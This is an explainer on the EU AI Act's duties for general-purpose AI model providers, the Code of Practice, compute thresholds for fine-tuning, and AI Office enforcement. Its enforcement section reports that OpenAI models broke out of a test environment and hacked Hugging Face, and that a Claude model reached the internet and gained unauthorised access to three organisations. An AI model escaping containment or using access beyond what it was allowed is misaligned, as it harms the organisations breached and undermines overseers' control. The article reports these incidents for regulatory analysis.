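# Oliver Patel on the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and the Code of Practice

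## Who is Oliver Patel, and what are the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models?

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. Most of them cover finished AI products and how people use them, but one chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which are roughly what people call "foundation models". These models can competently do a wide range of tasks, and companies can build them into many different products. Few companies can afford to train one from scratch, and many build on a model that someone else has trained. Oliver Patel writes for the people in those companies who have to work out what the law requires of their employer.

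Oliver Patel is Head of Enterprise AI Governance at AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company with more than 95,000 employees, according to his April keynote slides, *Frontier Challenges in Enterprise AI Governance* (Patel, 2026). He also sits on the board of the IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, and teaches its certificate in AI governance. His IAPP profile, *Oliver Patel, AIGP, CIPP/E*, lists earlier work as a researcher at University College London for several years and as Head of Inbound Data Flows in the UK government, where he led the work on the "data adequacy" agreements, which let personal data move freely between the EU and the UK. He was also Director of Public Policy at Holistic AI, an AI risk management company.

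Patel's newsletter, *Enterprise AI Governance*, had nearly 8,000 subscribers in April 2026. He announced a book, *Fundamentals of AI Governance*, for September 2026, and a speaker biography, ISG's *Oliver Patel*, gives the same date. He describes the book as a visual guide to putting AI governance into practice inside companies, with more than 150 "cheat sheets", his one-page summaries. The slides are labelled "personal views only", so AstraZeneca does not endorse them. In both the slides and the newsletter, Patel says he is not giving legal advice and refers readers to a qualified lawyer. This disclaimer matters because he specialises in compressing long legal texts into a single graphic, and companies have to follow the law where it differs from his summaries.

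### Models and systems

In the April slides, Patel sorts the Act into five categories: prohibited practices, high-risk AI systems, systems that need transparency, GPAI models, and GPAI models with systemic risk. The list is handy, but the first three categories cover AI systems and what people do with them, while the last two cover the models inside those systems. One product can therefore fall under both sets of rules, with a different company responsible for each.

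Suppose a drug company builds an internal assistant to answer employees' questions. It pays a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable models) for access to a language model, writes instructions for it, connects it to company documents and adds a chat window. The lab's product is a GPAI model, and the assistant built on it is an AI system. *Recital 97* (on artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the explanatory paragraphs that come before the Act's articles, says that a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface.

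*Article 3*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a GPAI model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. So the lab is the provider of the model, and the drug company is the provider of the assistant. This is true even if the drug company keeps the tool in-house, because "putting into service" includes supply for a company's own use. The drug company is also the assistant's deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system under its authority. It is not a provider of the model unless it alters the model very heavily.

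Other arrangements shift the roles:

| Arrangement | Model provider | Provider of the AI system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug company builds an assistant on the lab's model | Lab | Drug company | Drug company |
| The drug company subscribes to the lab's own chatbot | Lab | Lab | Drug company |
| The drug company buys an assistant that a software firm built on the lab's model | Lab | Software firm | Drug company |

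The Act's term "downstream provider" can mislead because it covers any provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model, including a lab that builds a chatbot on its own model. "Downstream company" ordinarily means a company that builds on another company's model or uses a system that contains one. This excludes the lab but includes companies that are only deployers.

The Act also uses the term "general-purpose AI system" for a system that keeps the breadth of its underlying model. A workplace assistant probably counts as one if it helps with anything an employee types, but probably not if it only handles expense claims. In both cases, the lab keeps the duties that apply to the model. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which carry out actions such as sending emails or editing files. The European Commission's help desk for the Act advises that an agent will typically contain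 a GPAI model and will count as an AI system, since it usually has some form of interface.

If a company trains its own GPAI model, builds it into a product and sells the product, the model counts as placed on the market, and the company must meet the duties for models as well as those for systems. Purely internal use is exempt from the model duties only if the process is not essential to a product or service for third parties and does not affect people's rights. A company might be able to claim this exemption for a model that tidies up meeting notes, but it would be hard to defend for one that screens job applicants. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

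### What counts as a general-purpose model

Article 3 defines a GPAI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition mentions training on large amounts of data by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data without human labels, as typical but does not require it. The definition applies however a company places the model on the market. Models still in research, development or prototyping are excluded until they are placed on the market.

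How many tasks make a wide range? The article gives no number. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025, supply a rough test, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises. It has two parts, and a model has to meet both:

- its training used more than 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that make up a computation);
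- it can generate language, as text or audio, or else images or video from text.

The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a large dataset. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, a token being a word or part of a word. For one billion parameters, 10^23 FLOP corresponds to about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^23. A billion parameters is small by current standards, so the model behind any mainstream chatbot will almost certainly exceed the threshold.

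The test is only an indication. A model may exceed the compute threshold but lack the significant generality the definition requires, or fall below the threshold and still be general enough to qualify. For a drug company, the second part of the test, whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text, matters as much as the first. A model that only predicts the shapes of proteins would not meet it, however much compute its training took.

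The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so companies have a strong practical reason to start there.

The Act has a stricter tier for GPAI models with systemic risk. This risk must stem from "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and must be able to spread widely, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. By the same rule of thumb, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would reach this threshold. It is a hundred times the threshold in the guidelines and, unlike that one, is set in the Act itself.

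A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. In the notification, it can contest the presumption by arguing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from when the model met the threshold. If it accepts the argument, they stop applying when the provider learns of the decision. The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the stricter tier if it judges that the model equals the most advanced ones in capabilities or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts.

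The tier is meant for the most advanced models, but the 10^25 threshold is fixed, so as training runs grow, the presumption will catch more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier. The Commission has a duty to adjust the threshold when technology requires it. If the drug company uses a frontier lab's newest model, that model will very likely be in this tier, but the extra duties fall on the lab.

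### When the rules apply

The duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. They cover documentation, copyright and a public summary of training content, plus safety and security for models in the stricter tier. For the first year, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, offered leniency to companies that had signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary code for showing compliance. It would treat them as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties in full, including through fines.

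Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The deadline depends on when the model was released, even if the assistant built on it launched later. If the drug company launched its assistant in 2026 on a model that the lab had released in early 2025, the lab still has until August 2027 to meet its duties for that model, and the drug company may get less detailed documentation than it would for a newer one.

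### What the AI Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July. The Omnibus mainly delays the rules for high-risk AI systems. Those for systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems connected with products already under EU safety law apply from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It softens the duty to train staff, so companies must support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

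The GPAI chapter, Articles 51 to 56, is almost unchanged. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the final text point by point and shows only one amendment to the chapter. It replaces Article 56(6), which allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice by an implementing act, a type of binding measure. The Commission loses that power and must instead publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. The recital on this change explains that codes have "limited legal effect" and that following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

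The Omnibus did not move any of the three GPAI dates. The law firm Steptoe advised clients that it does not suspend or delay the obligations for GPAI models. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, lists eight changes for companies to prioritise, none of which alters a model provider's duties under the GPAI chapter.

Some amendments elsewhere in the Act affect companies that build on these models. The AI Office now has exclusive competence over AI systems where the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the GPAI model underneath, with exceptions for certain sectors. The lab's own chatbot would normally fall to the AI Office. A national authority supervises the drug company's assistant, because the drug company and the lab are unrelated. A national authority also supervises the drug company when it only uses the lab's chatbot, even though the AI Office supervises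 the lab for the same product. If the drug company built the model into a high-risk system, the amended Article 25(4) would require the two companies to agree in writing on what information and technical access the lab must supply. Under the Omnibus, breaches of that article can now bring a fine.

Patel followed the negotiations closely in the newsletter. The 44th issue, *EU AI Act Amendments Cheat Sheet* (Patel, 2026), compared the positions of the Commission, the Council (which represents the member states) and the European Parliament shortly after Parliament's vote of 26 March. The final law has superseded all three positions, so the cheat sheet is no longer a reliable guide to the rules in force. Patel did note, though, that all three institutions were converging on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, and that date became law.

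In the same issue, Patel calls the Act "fiendishly complex" and finds it "telling" that substantive amendments were advancing before the law had fully taken effect. He attributes this to the difficulty of regulating AI as early as the EU did, which the UK government and others had warned about, and to growing pressure inside the EU to make life easier for businesses. The recitals of the Omnibus partly support his explanation. According to them, late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities made the compliance burden "heavier than expected", and the amendments are a simplification. But those delays concerned high-risk systems, so they are weak evidence that the EU moved too early on general-purpose models. The legislators changed one paragraph of the GPAI rules, which had by then applied for almost a year.

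## What must model providers do, and what does the Code of Practice add?

A model's provider remains responsible for the duties that apply to it. In *How to Govern Externally Provided AI*, the 34th issue of the newsletter, Patel advises companies to verify that their providers meet those duties and that any who have signed the Code of Practice follow it. The Act does not require customers to do this. Companies that follow this advice need to know what duties providers have and to whom, because much of what providers must write never reaches their customers.

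### The duties of every provider

Article 53 gives the provider of any GPAI model four main duties:

- It must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request.
- It must give information to companies that want to build the model into an AI system, so that they understand what it can and cannot do.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. EU law lets people copy works they can lawfully access for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has opted out, and the policy must include a way to detect and respect these opt-outs.
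- It must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, under Article 54.

Patel considers the most important part of the check to be obtaining the provider's "technical documentation" before building anything, and then adhering to it. His examples are instructions for use, the usage policy and the training data summary, which mostly fall under the second and fourth duties. The Act, however, uses "technical documentation" for the file kept for the authorities, which customers have no right to see. A provider may therefore lawfully refuse a customer that requests the documents under that name.

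The training-content summary is public, so any customer can check whether it exists. Providers fill in a template, naming the large public datasets they used and stating whether they also used licensed data, data from their own users or data generated by other AI models. For content scraped from the web, they list the top 10% of domains by volume, though smaller companies can list fewer. They do not have to list individual works, so a newspaper may learn that a lab scraped its site but not which articles the lab took.

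Open-source models get a partial exemption. If the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider publishes the weights (the model's trained parameters) along with information on its architecture and use, the provider is exempt from the first two duties and from appointing an EU representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the public summary. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model does not qualify if the provider charges for it, or if its licence bars commercial use or requires a separate agreement once a product has many users. Chambers, a legal publisher, also warns that open-source distribution does not automatically exempt a provider. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A drug company that downloads a small open model may therefore get only the documentation the developer chose to publish, without anyone breaking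 the law.

### The extra duties for models with systemic risk

Providers in the stricter tier must notify the Commission under Article 52 and meet four further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

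Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in this tier, so that customers would not have to guess which ones are in it. The Commission had not published the list when the law firm Metaverse Law wrote its guide to the rules.

Article 55 states these duties briefly and in open-ended terms. The Code of Practice supplies answers on which risks a lab should test for, what level of risk is too high and how many days count as undue delay, none of which Article 55 specifies.

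### How the Code came about, and its first two chapters

Independent experts wrote the Code in a process run by the AI Office. The Code went through three drafts before the final version of 10 July 2025. Deloitte counts more than 1,400 stakeholders in the consultation and attributes the Code's two-month delay to substantive disagreements among them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all model providers, while the chapter on safety and security concerns only the few whose models carry systemic risk.

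The transparency chapter consists mostly of a Model Documentation Form, which providers fill in for each model. According to the law firm Skadden (2025), the form covers the model's architecture and size, its licence, its intended and acceptable uses, and how the provider trained it and on what data. The form marks which entries are for the AI Office, which for national authorities and which for downstream companies.

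In the copyright chapter, signatories promise that their web crawlers will not bypass paywalls and will follow robots.txt, the file that specifies which parts of a website crawlers may visit. Their crawlers will also avoid sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. Signatories also promise to limit the risk that the model reproduces protected works in its output, and to give rightsholders a contact point for complaints.

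### One model's path through the safety chapter

Suppose the lab that supplies the drug company is training a successor to its current model and expects the new model to pass the systemic-risk threshold. The lab has signed the whole Code.

The lab starts with a safety and security framework that sets out how it will assess and limit risk across all its models of this kind. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days after that. The framework also specifies points during development, such as a certain amount of training compute, at which the lab will run lighter evaluations before the model is finished.

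The lab then identifies the risks. Four are compulsory for every signatory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, for instance that the model makes it much easier for someone to carry out an attack;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- cyber offence, meaning that the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
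- harmful manipulation, meaning that it enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

The lab must also look for others, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.

For each risk, the lab evaluates what the model can do. For the biological part of the first risk, it might test whether the model helps a novice plan steps that normally take a trained specialist. Under the Code, independent outside evaluators should also take part. The lab may do without them if it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

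The lab then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework has already divided each risk into tiers, defined mainly by a model's capabilities. To make the decision, the lab works out which tier the new model has reached, allowing a safety margin for error in its tests. If the risk is not acceptable, the lab must either add safeguards and assess the model again or hold back the release. The lab sets the tiers and makes the decision itself, and the AI Office does not license models.

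By the time the model goes on the market, the lab must send the AI Office a model report with the evaluation results, the safeguards and the reasons for accepting the risk. A lab acting in good faith can send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to send the full one. Customers will normally see at most a published summary, so the drug company cannot check the lab's safety case itself.

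After release, the lab keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents. The first report is due within a fixed number of days after the lab learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
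| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The Code requires signatories to send an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. A provider that has not signed only has to meet the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

### What signing does in law

Commentators disagree about how much legal protection signing the Code gives. The law firm RPC's briefing *Navigating the AI Act* (2025) says that providers who sign the Code and comply with it "will be deemed to comply" with the Act's GPAI duties. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* similarly describes non-signatories as lacking "a presumption of compliance". In a dispute, such a presumption would require the Commission to prove that a signatory had broken the law.

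The Act does not support this reading. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let providers "rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. They grant a presumption of conformity only to providers that follow such a standard. Article 56, which governs how codes are drawn up, does not add a presumption for codes, and the recital in the AI Omnibus rules one out. The Code's own statement of objectives also says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

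The law firm Covington (2025) expected the Commission to adopt the Code formally through an implementing act, but the Omnibus has since removed that option. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate voluntary tool, and that is the highest status it can now have.

Signing still has practical value. Under the guidelines, the Commission will supervise signatories mainly by checking whether they keep to the Code, and Skadden points out that adherence also counts when the Commission sets a fine. Wharton is right that non-signatories have more to prove, because they must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The guidelines suggest that they compare their measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warn that they may face more requests for information.

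Customers can tell which standard to hold a provider to by whether it has signed the Code. Patel advises them to ask every provider about the Act and only signatories about the Code, which matches the law.

### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the full Code. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM from the United States, and Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Europe. The other twelve are Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

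Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code of Practice, and it is not on the list of signatories. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, three Chinese developers of widely used open-weight models, are also absent. All four companies must still meet the Act's obligations for any GPAI model they place on the EU market.

### The AI Office's powers and how it has used them

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had four main tools. It can demand documents and information (Article 91). If the answers are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and require access to it, including its source code (Article 92). The Commission can then order a provider to comply or to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million, or up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds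 €500 million (Article 101). It can also fine a provider for giving a misleading answer to a request or refusing access to a model.

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the Office, infers from the questions that it expected providers to have already classified their models, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to meet the same duties. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions on Article 55. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports more than 30 recipients. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish site TIC's en la Web, describes two tracks, one on the safety of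 the most advanced models and one on copyright and transparency. The second was aimed especially at providers that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a training-content summary.

The hardest case so far concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and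 what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Bloomberg then reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). No report so far describes a fine or an order to restrict or withdraw a model.

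It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Lawyers quoted in October argued that they fall under the Act's exclusion for research and testing before release. Bloomberg's sources suggested that they could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The guidelines give that view some support, because under them a model's life begins with its main training run and providers are expected to manage systemic risk from then on. But guidelines cannot widen the Act's scope, and the answer may also depend on whether the models were already on sale when they escaped. If the Code covers the breaches, its five-day reporting deadline applied, because both companies signed it.

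A finding against a lab would also affect its customers. In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to the German site KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). A company with an assistant built on such a model would have to replace the model or switch the assistant off. Downstream providers can also act earlier, through a complaint channel the AI Office has opened for them. They can use it when a model provider falls short on documentation, copyright or security, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The drug company could complain if the lab withheld the information it owes under Article 53.

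### Criticism of the Code

Meta objected that the Code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the Act. The standard reply is that the Code is voluntary and, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes from its text, is meant to help providers meet existing duties without creating new ones. That is legally correct, but it does not fully answer Meta. The Act does not contain the Code's five-day deadline or its requirement for outside evaluators. A company that refuses to sign will still have to explain to the AI Office why its own measures are as good as the Code's, so in practice the Code puts some pressure even on Meta.

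Google signed the Code, but warned that the rules could slow down releases and expose trade secrets. The worry about delays looks overstated, since providers don't need the AI Office's approval to launch a model. As for trade secrets, the sensitive documents go to the authorities, and the Act requires them to keep the documents confidential. xAI refused to sign the copyright chapter, which it considered overreach.

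Authors, publishers and other rightsholders made the opposite complaint. In July 2025 a broad coalition of their organisations called the Code and the training-content template a missed opportunity, with too little detail for anyone to find out whether a lab had used a particular work. The defence is that the Code can only explain duties already in the Act, and the Act's recitals state that the AI Office will not check training data work by work. The coalition's objection is therefore really to what the legislators decided. Its members do benefit when the AI Office pursues missing summaries, because without a summary they cannot tell which sites a lab scraped.

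Human-rights groups objected when the Code's drafters removed large-scale discrimination from the list of compulsory risks. The final Code still requires signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights, but they must assess such a risk in full only if they first conclude that it is systemic. They must always assess the four risks on the list.

For a customer, the most important criticism is that the system relies on what providers report about themselves. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society, other civil-society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell asked the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where needed, fines and removal from the market. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European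 Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. The Code does provide for outside evaluators, and the AI Office has the power to test models itself, but labs can sometimes do without the evaluators and there is no public record yet of the Office using that power. Until it does, a customer that follows Patel's advice can confirm that a provider has signed the Code and published its summary, but has to take most of the safety work on trust.

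## When does changing a model make a company its provider?

When a company builds on a lab's model, the lab normally keeps the model provider's duties, but a company that changes the model enough can take on some of them. In the 34th issue of the newsletter, Patel warns companies to track any fine-tuning of a GPAI model that uses "extremely large amounts of compute", because crossing certain thresholds can make them model providers. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. A drug company might do this so that its assistant handles clinical trial vocabulary correctly.

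The issue gives no figures for these thresholds. They come from the Commission's guidelines, because the Act itself has none.

### The one-third test

According to the Act's recitals, fine-tuning can turn one model into a new one, but no article specifies how much fine-tuning that takes. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

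*General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, treats significant change as the core test and the one-third figure as only a rule of thumb. That fits the guidelines, though the European Commission blurs the point in its FAQ by equating the "exceptional circumstances" in which a modifier becomes a provider with crossing the one-third threshold.

The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters takes about ten times as much compute as fine-tuning one with 7 billion on the same documents. A fixed compute threshold could therefore make the company that modified the large model a provider, but not the company that made the same change to the small one.

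The test assumes that the company knows how much compute the original took, and often it doesn't. In its FAQ, the European Commission lists computational resources among the contents of the file for the authorities, but not among the information that providers owe to downstream companies. If a company cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it either, the guidelines substitute a fixed line:

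- for a model with systemic risk, a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24;
- for any other GPAI model, a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

These fallbacks are normally stricter than the actual threshold. If a lab used 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a frontier model, the actual threshold would be a third of that, about 1.7 × 10^25, which is five times the fallback. A company planning very heavy fine-tuning therefore has good reason to ask the lab how much compute it used to train the model.

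### A worked example

Take an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The guidelines accept the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, which gives:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the drug company fine-tunes the model on 1 billion tokens of its own documents. By the same formula, this takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or one five-thousandth of the threshold. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so the result depends only on the amount of data. To reach the threshold, the drug company would have to train on a third as many tokens as the developer did, or 5 trillion in this example.

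If the developer never disclosed how much data it used and the drug company cannot otherwise estimate the compute, the lower fallback threshold applies, provided the model is not in the systemic-risk tier. The company reaches that threshold after training on about 79 billion tokens.

The guidelines also allow an estimate from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The table uses the guidelines' assumptions for the H100, a common chip, that it has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of it.

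| Training the 70-billion-parameter model further | Tokens | FLOP | Time on 32 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the drug company's documents | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 | About 7 hours |
| Reaching the fallback line | 79 billion | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 24 days |
| Reaching the one-third line | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | About 4 years |

Patel's phrase "extremely large" fits the one-third threshold, which no ordinary fine-tuning project will approach. It fits the lower fallback threshold less well, because a large company adapting a model to a whole scientific field could reach it in a month on fairly modest equipment.

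The guidelines have no rule on whether to add together the compute used in successive rounds of fine-tuning. A company that retrains its model every month would be prudent to keep a running total. Recording compute in a central catalogue, as Patel recommends, makes this easier.

Many companies fine-tune a model without ever holding its weights. They upload examples through the lab's interface, and the lab's computers run the training. The European Commission would decide case by case whether the lab or its customer had modified the model, and it says control over the weights may be an important factor. When the weights never leave the lab, that should make the Commission less likely to treat the customer as having modified the model, though it still could.

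### What the new provider has to do

A company that becomes a provider by changing a model takes on the duties of Article 53, but only for its own modification. Its documentation covers what it changed, and its copyright policy and public summary cover only the data it added. A company from outside the EU also needs a representative there. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls the duties manageable, partly because companies usually need the same records for other purposes.

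The original provider keeps its own duties. Both companies may then have to comply with the GPAI rules, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) warns that it is not always clear which company is responsible for what, and suggests that they settle this by contract.

The company's duties are much heavier if the original model carries systemic risk. The European Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, so the company must notify the Commission and meet the stricter tier's duties, including model evaluations and incident reporting. The guidelines do not explain how to limit these duties to the modification, and it is hard to see how anyone could test a modification's safety separately from the model.

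A company could also move a model into the stricter tier by modifying it, because the compute already used to train the inherited weights counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If the drug company used more than 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model in the example, the total would pass 10^25.

### Becoming a provider without any training

Under a separate rule in Article 25, a company becomes the provider of an AI system if it changes the system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. This rule doesn't depend on compute, and it covers general-purpose systems such as chatbots. The lab remains the provider of the underlying model.

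Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool puts a job description and a batch of CVs into a prompt and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Although the company has not trained anything, it takes on a provider's duties for a high-risk system because recruitment is one of the Act's listed high-risk uses. Those duties apply from December 2027.

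The same article covers a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modifies one. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a tool for screening job applicants, then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, gives it their attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos. These changes probably count as a substantial modification. It is less clear whether changing only the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings would count, even though this might affect who gets an interview.

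General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. If everyone at the drug company can use one, human resources staff might ask it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. The assistant would then play some part in recruitment, even though nobody had built a recruiting tool. Schnurr argues that a low threshold here would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems, which would conflict with the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. CERRE's corporate members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and such companies have an interest in a high threshold. The concern is still reasonable, because almost any large employer with a chatbot could be in this position.

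According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk systems cover providers that present a system as broadly applicable. Unless they exclude high-risk uses, they will be taken to intend those uses as well. A system can fall outside the high-risk category if it only does preparatory work for a human decision. Pointing a recruiter to relevant data could qualify, but recommending or evaluating a candidate would not.

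If the drug company built the assistant itself, it is already the system's provider. Unless it is ready to meet the high-risk rules, its instructions for use should say that staff must not use the assistant to assess candidates. A written exclusion would be a weak defence, though, if the company knew that its recruiters were ranking applicants with the tool every week.

The rule is hardest to apply to AI agents. An agent with access to a company's files and software might take a step that belongs to a high-risk area. Article 25 applies to a company that changed the system's purpose, but as Schnurr notes, there may have been no decision to use the agent in that area.

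Patel's warning in issue 34 covers only compute. For most companies, Article 25 is the more likely way to become a provider by accident, because a single department can trigger it with a subscription and a prompt. The two routes lead to different duties, so a company that has checked its compute still needs to check whether Article 25 applies.

### Models used only in-house

A company that fine-tunes a model past the threshold but never sells the result may avoid a model provider's duties under a narrow exemption for internal use. The European Commission withholds the exemption when a product or service for outsiders depends on the model or when people's rights are at stake.

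If the drug company used a heavily modified model to screen reports of side effects, the model would probably fall outside the exemption, because monitoring side effects is part of selling medicines. The exemption would be more likely to apply if the company used the model to search old laboratory notebooks for research ideas. Many cases will be less obvious, and the guidelines leave them to be assessed individually.

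The exemption concerns only the duties for models, so the rules for AI systems still apply to the notebook tool.

A company can also become a model's provider without changing it. Suppose the drug company's American subsidiary obtains a model from a developer that has clearly ruled out any use in the EU. If the drug company then builds the model into a system for its European staff, under the guidelines it becomes the model's provider. Its duties would presumably cover the whole model, since there is no modification to limit them to, and would include documenting training that another company carried out. The drug company can avoid this by checking the licence before it brings the model into the EU.

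### Is compute the right measure?

The main objection to the one-third test is that a change can matter a great deal even if it takes little compute. The law firm DLA Piper points out that people have quickly changed the capabilities of open-weight models by fine-tuning them on fairly small datasets. artificialintelligenceact.eu also warns that a compute threshold may miss low-compute changes to a model's behaviour and risks. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, half a million times less than the threshold. Even if that fine-tuning taught the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, the company that did it would not count as a provider under the compute test.

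The test also has an odd result for the largest models. A company could use 10^25 FLOP to modify a frontier model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and stay well below the one-third threshold. If it used slightly more than 10^25 FLOP to train a new model, the Act would presume that the new model carried systemic risk.

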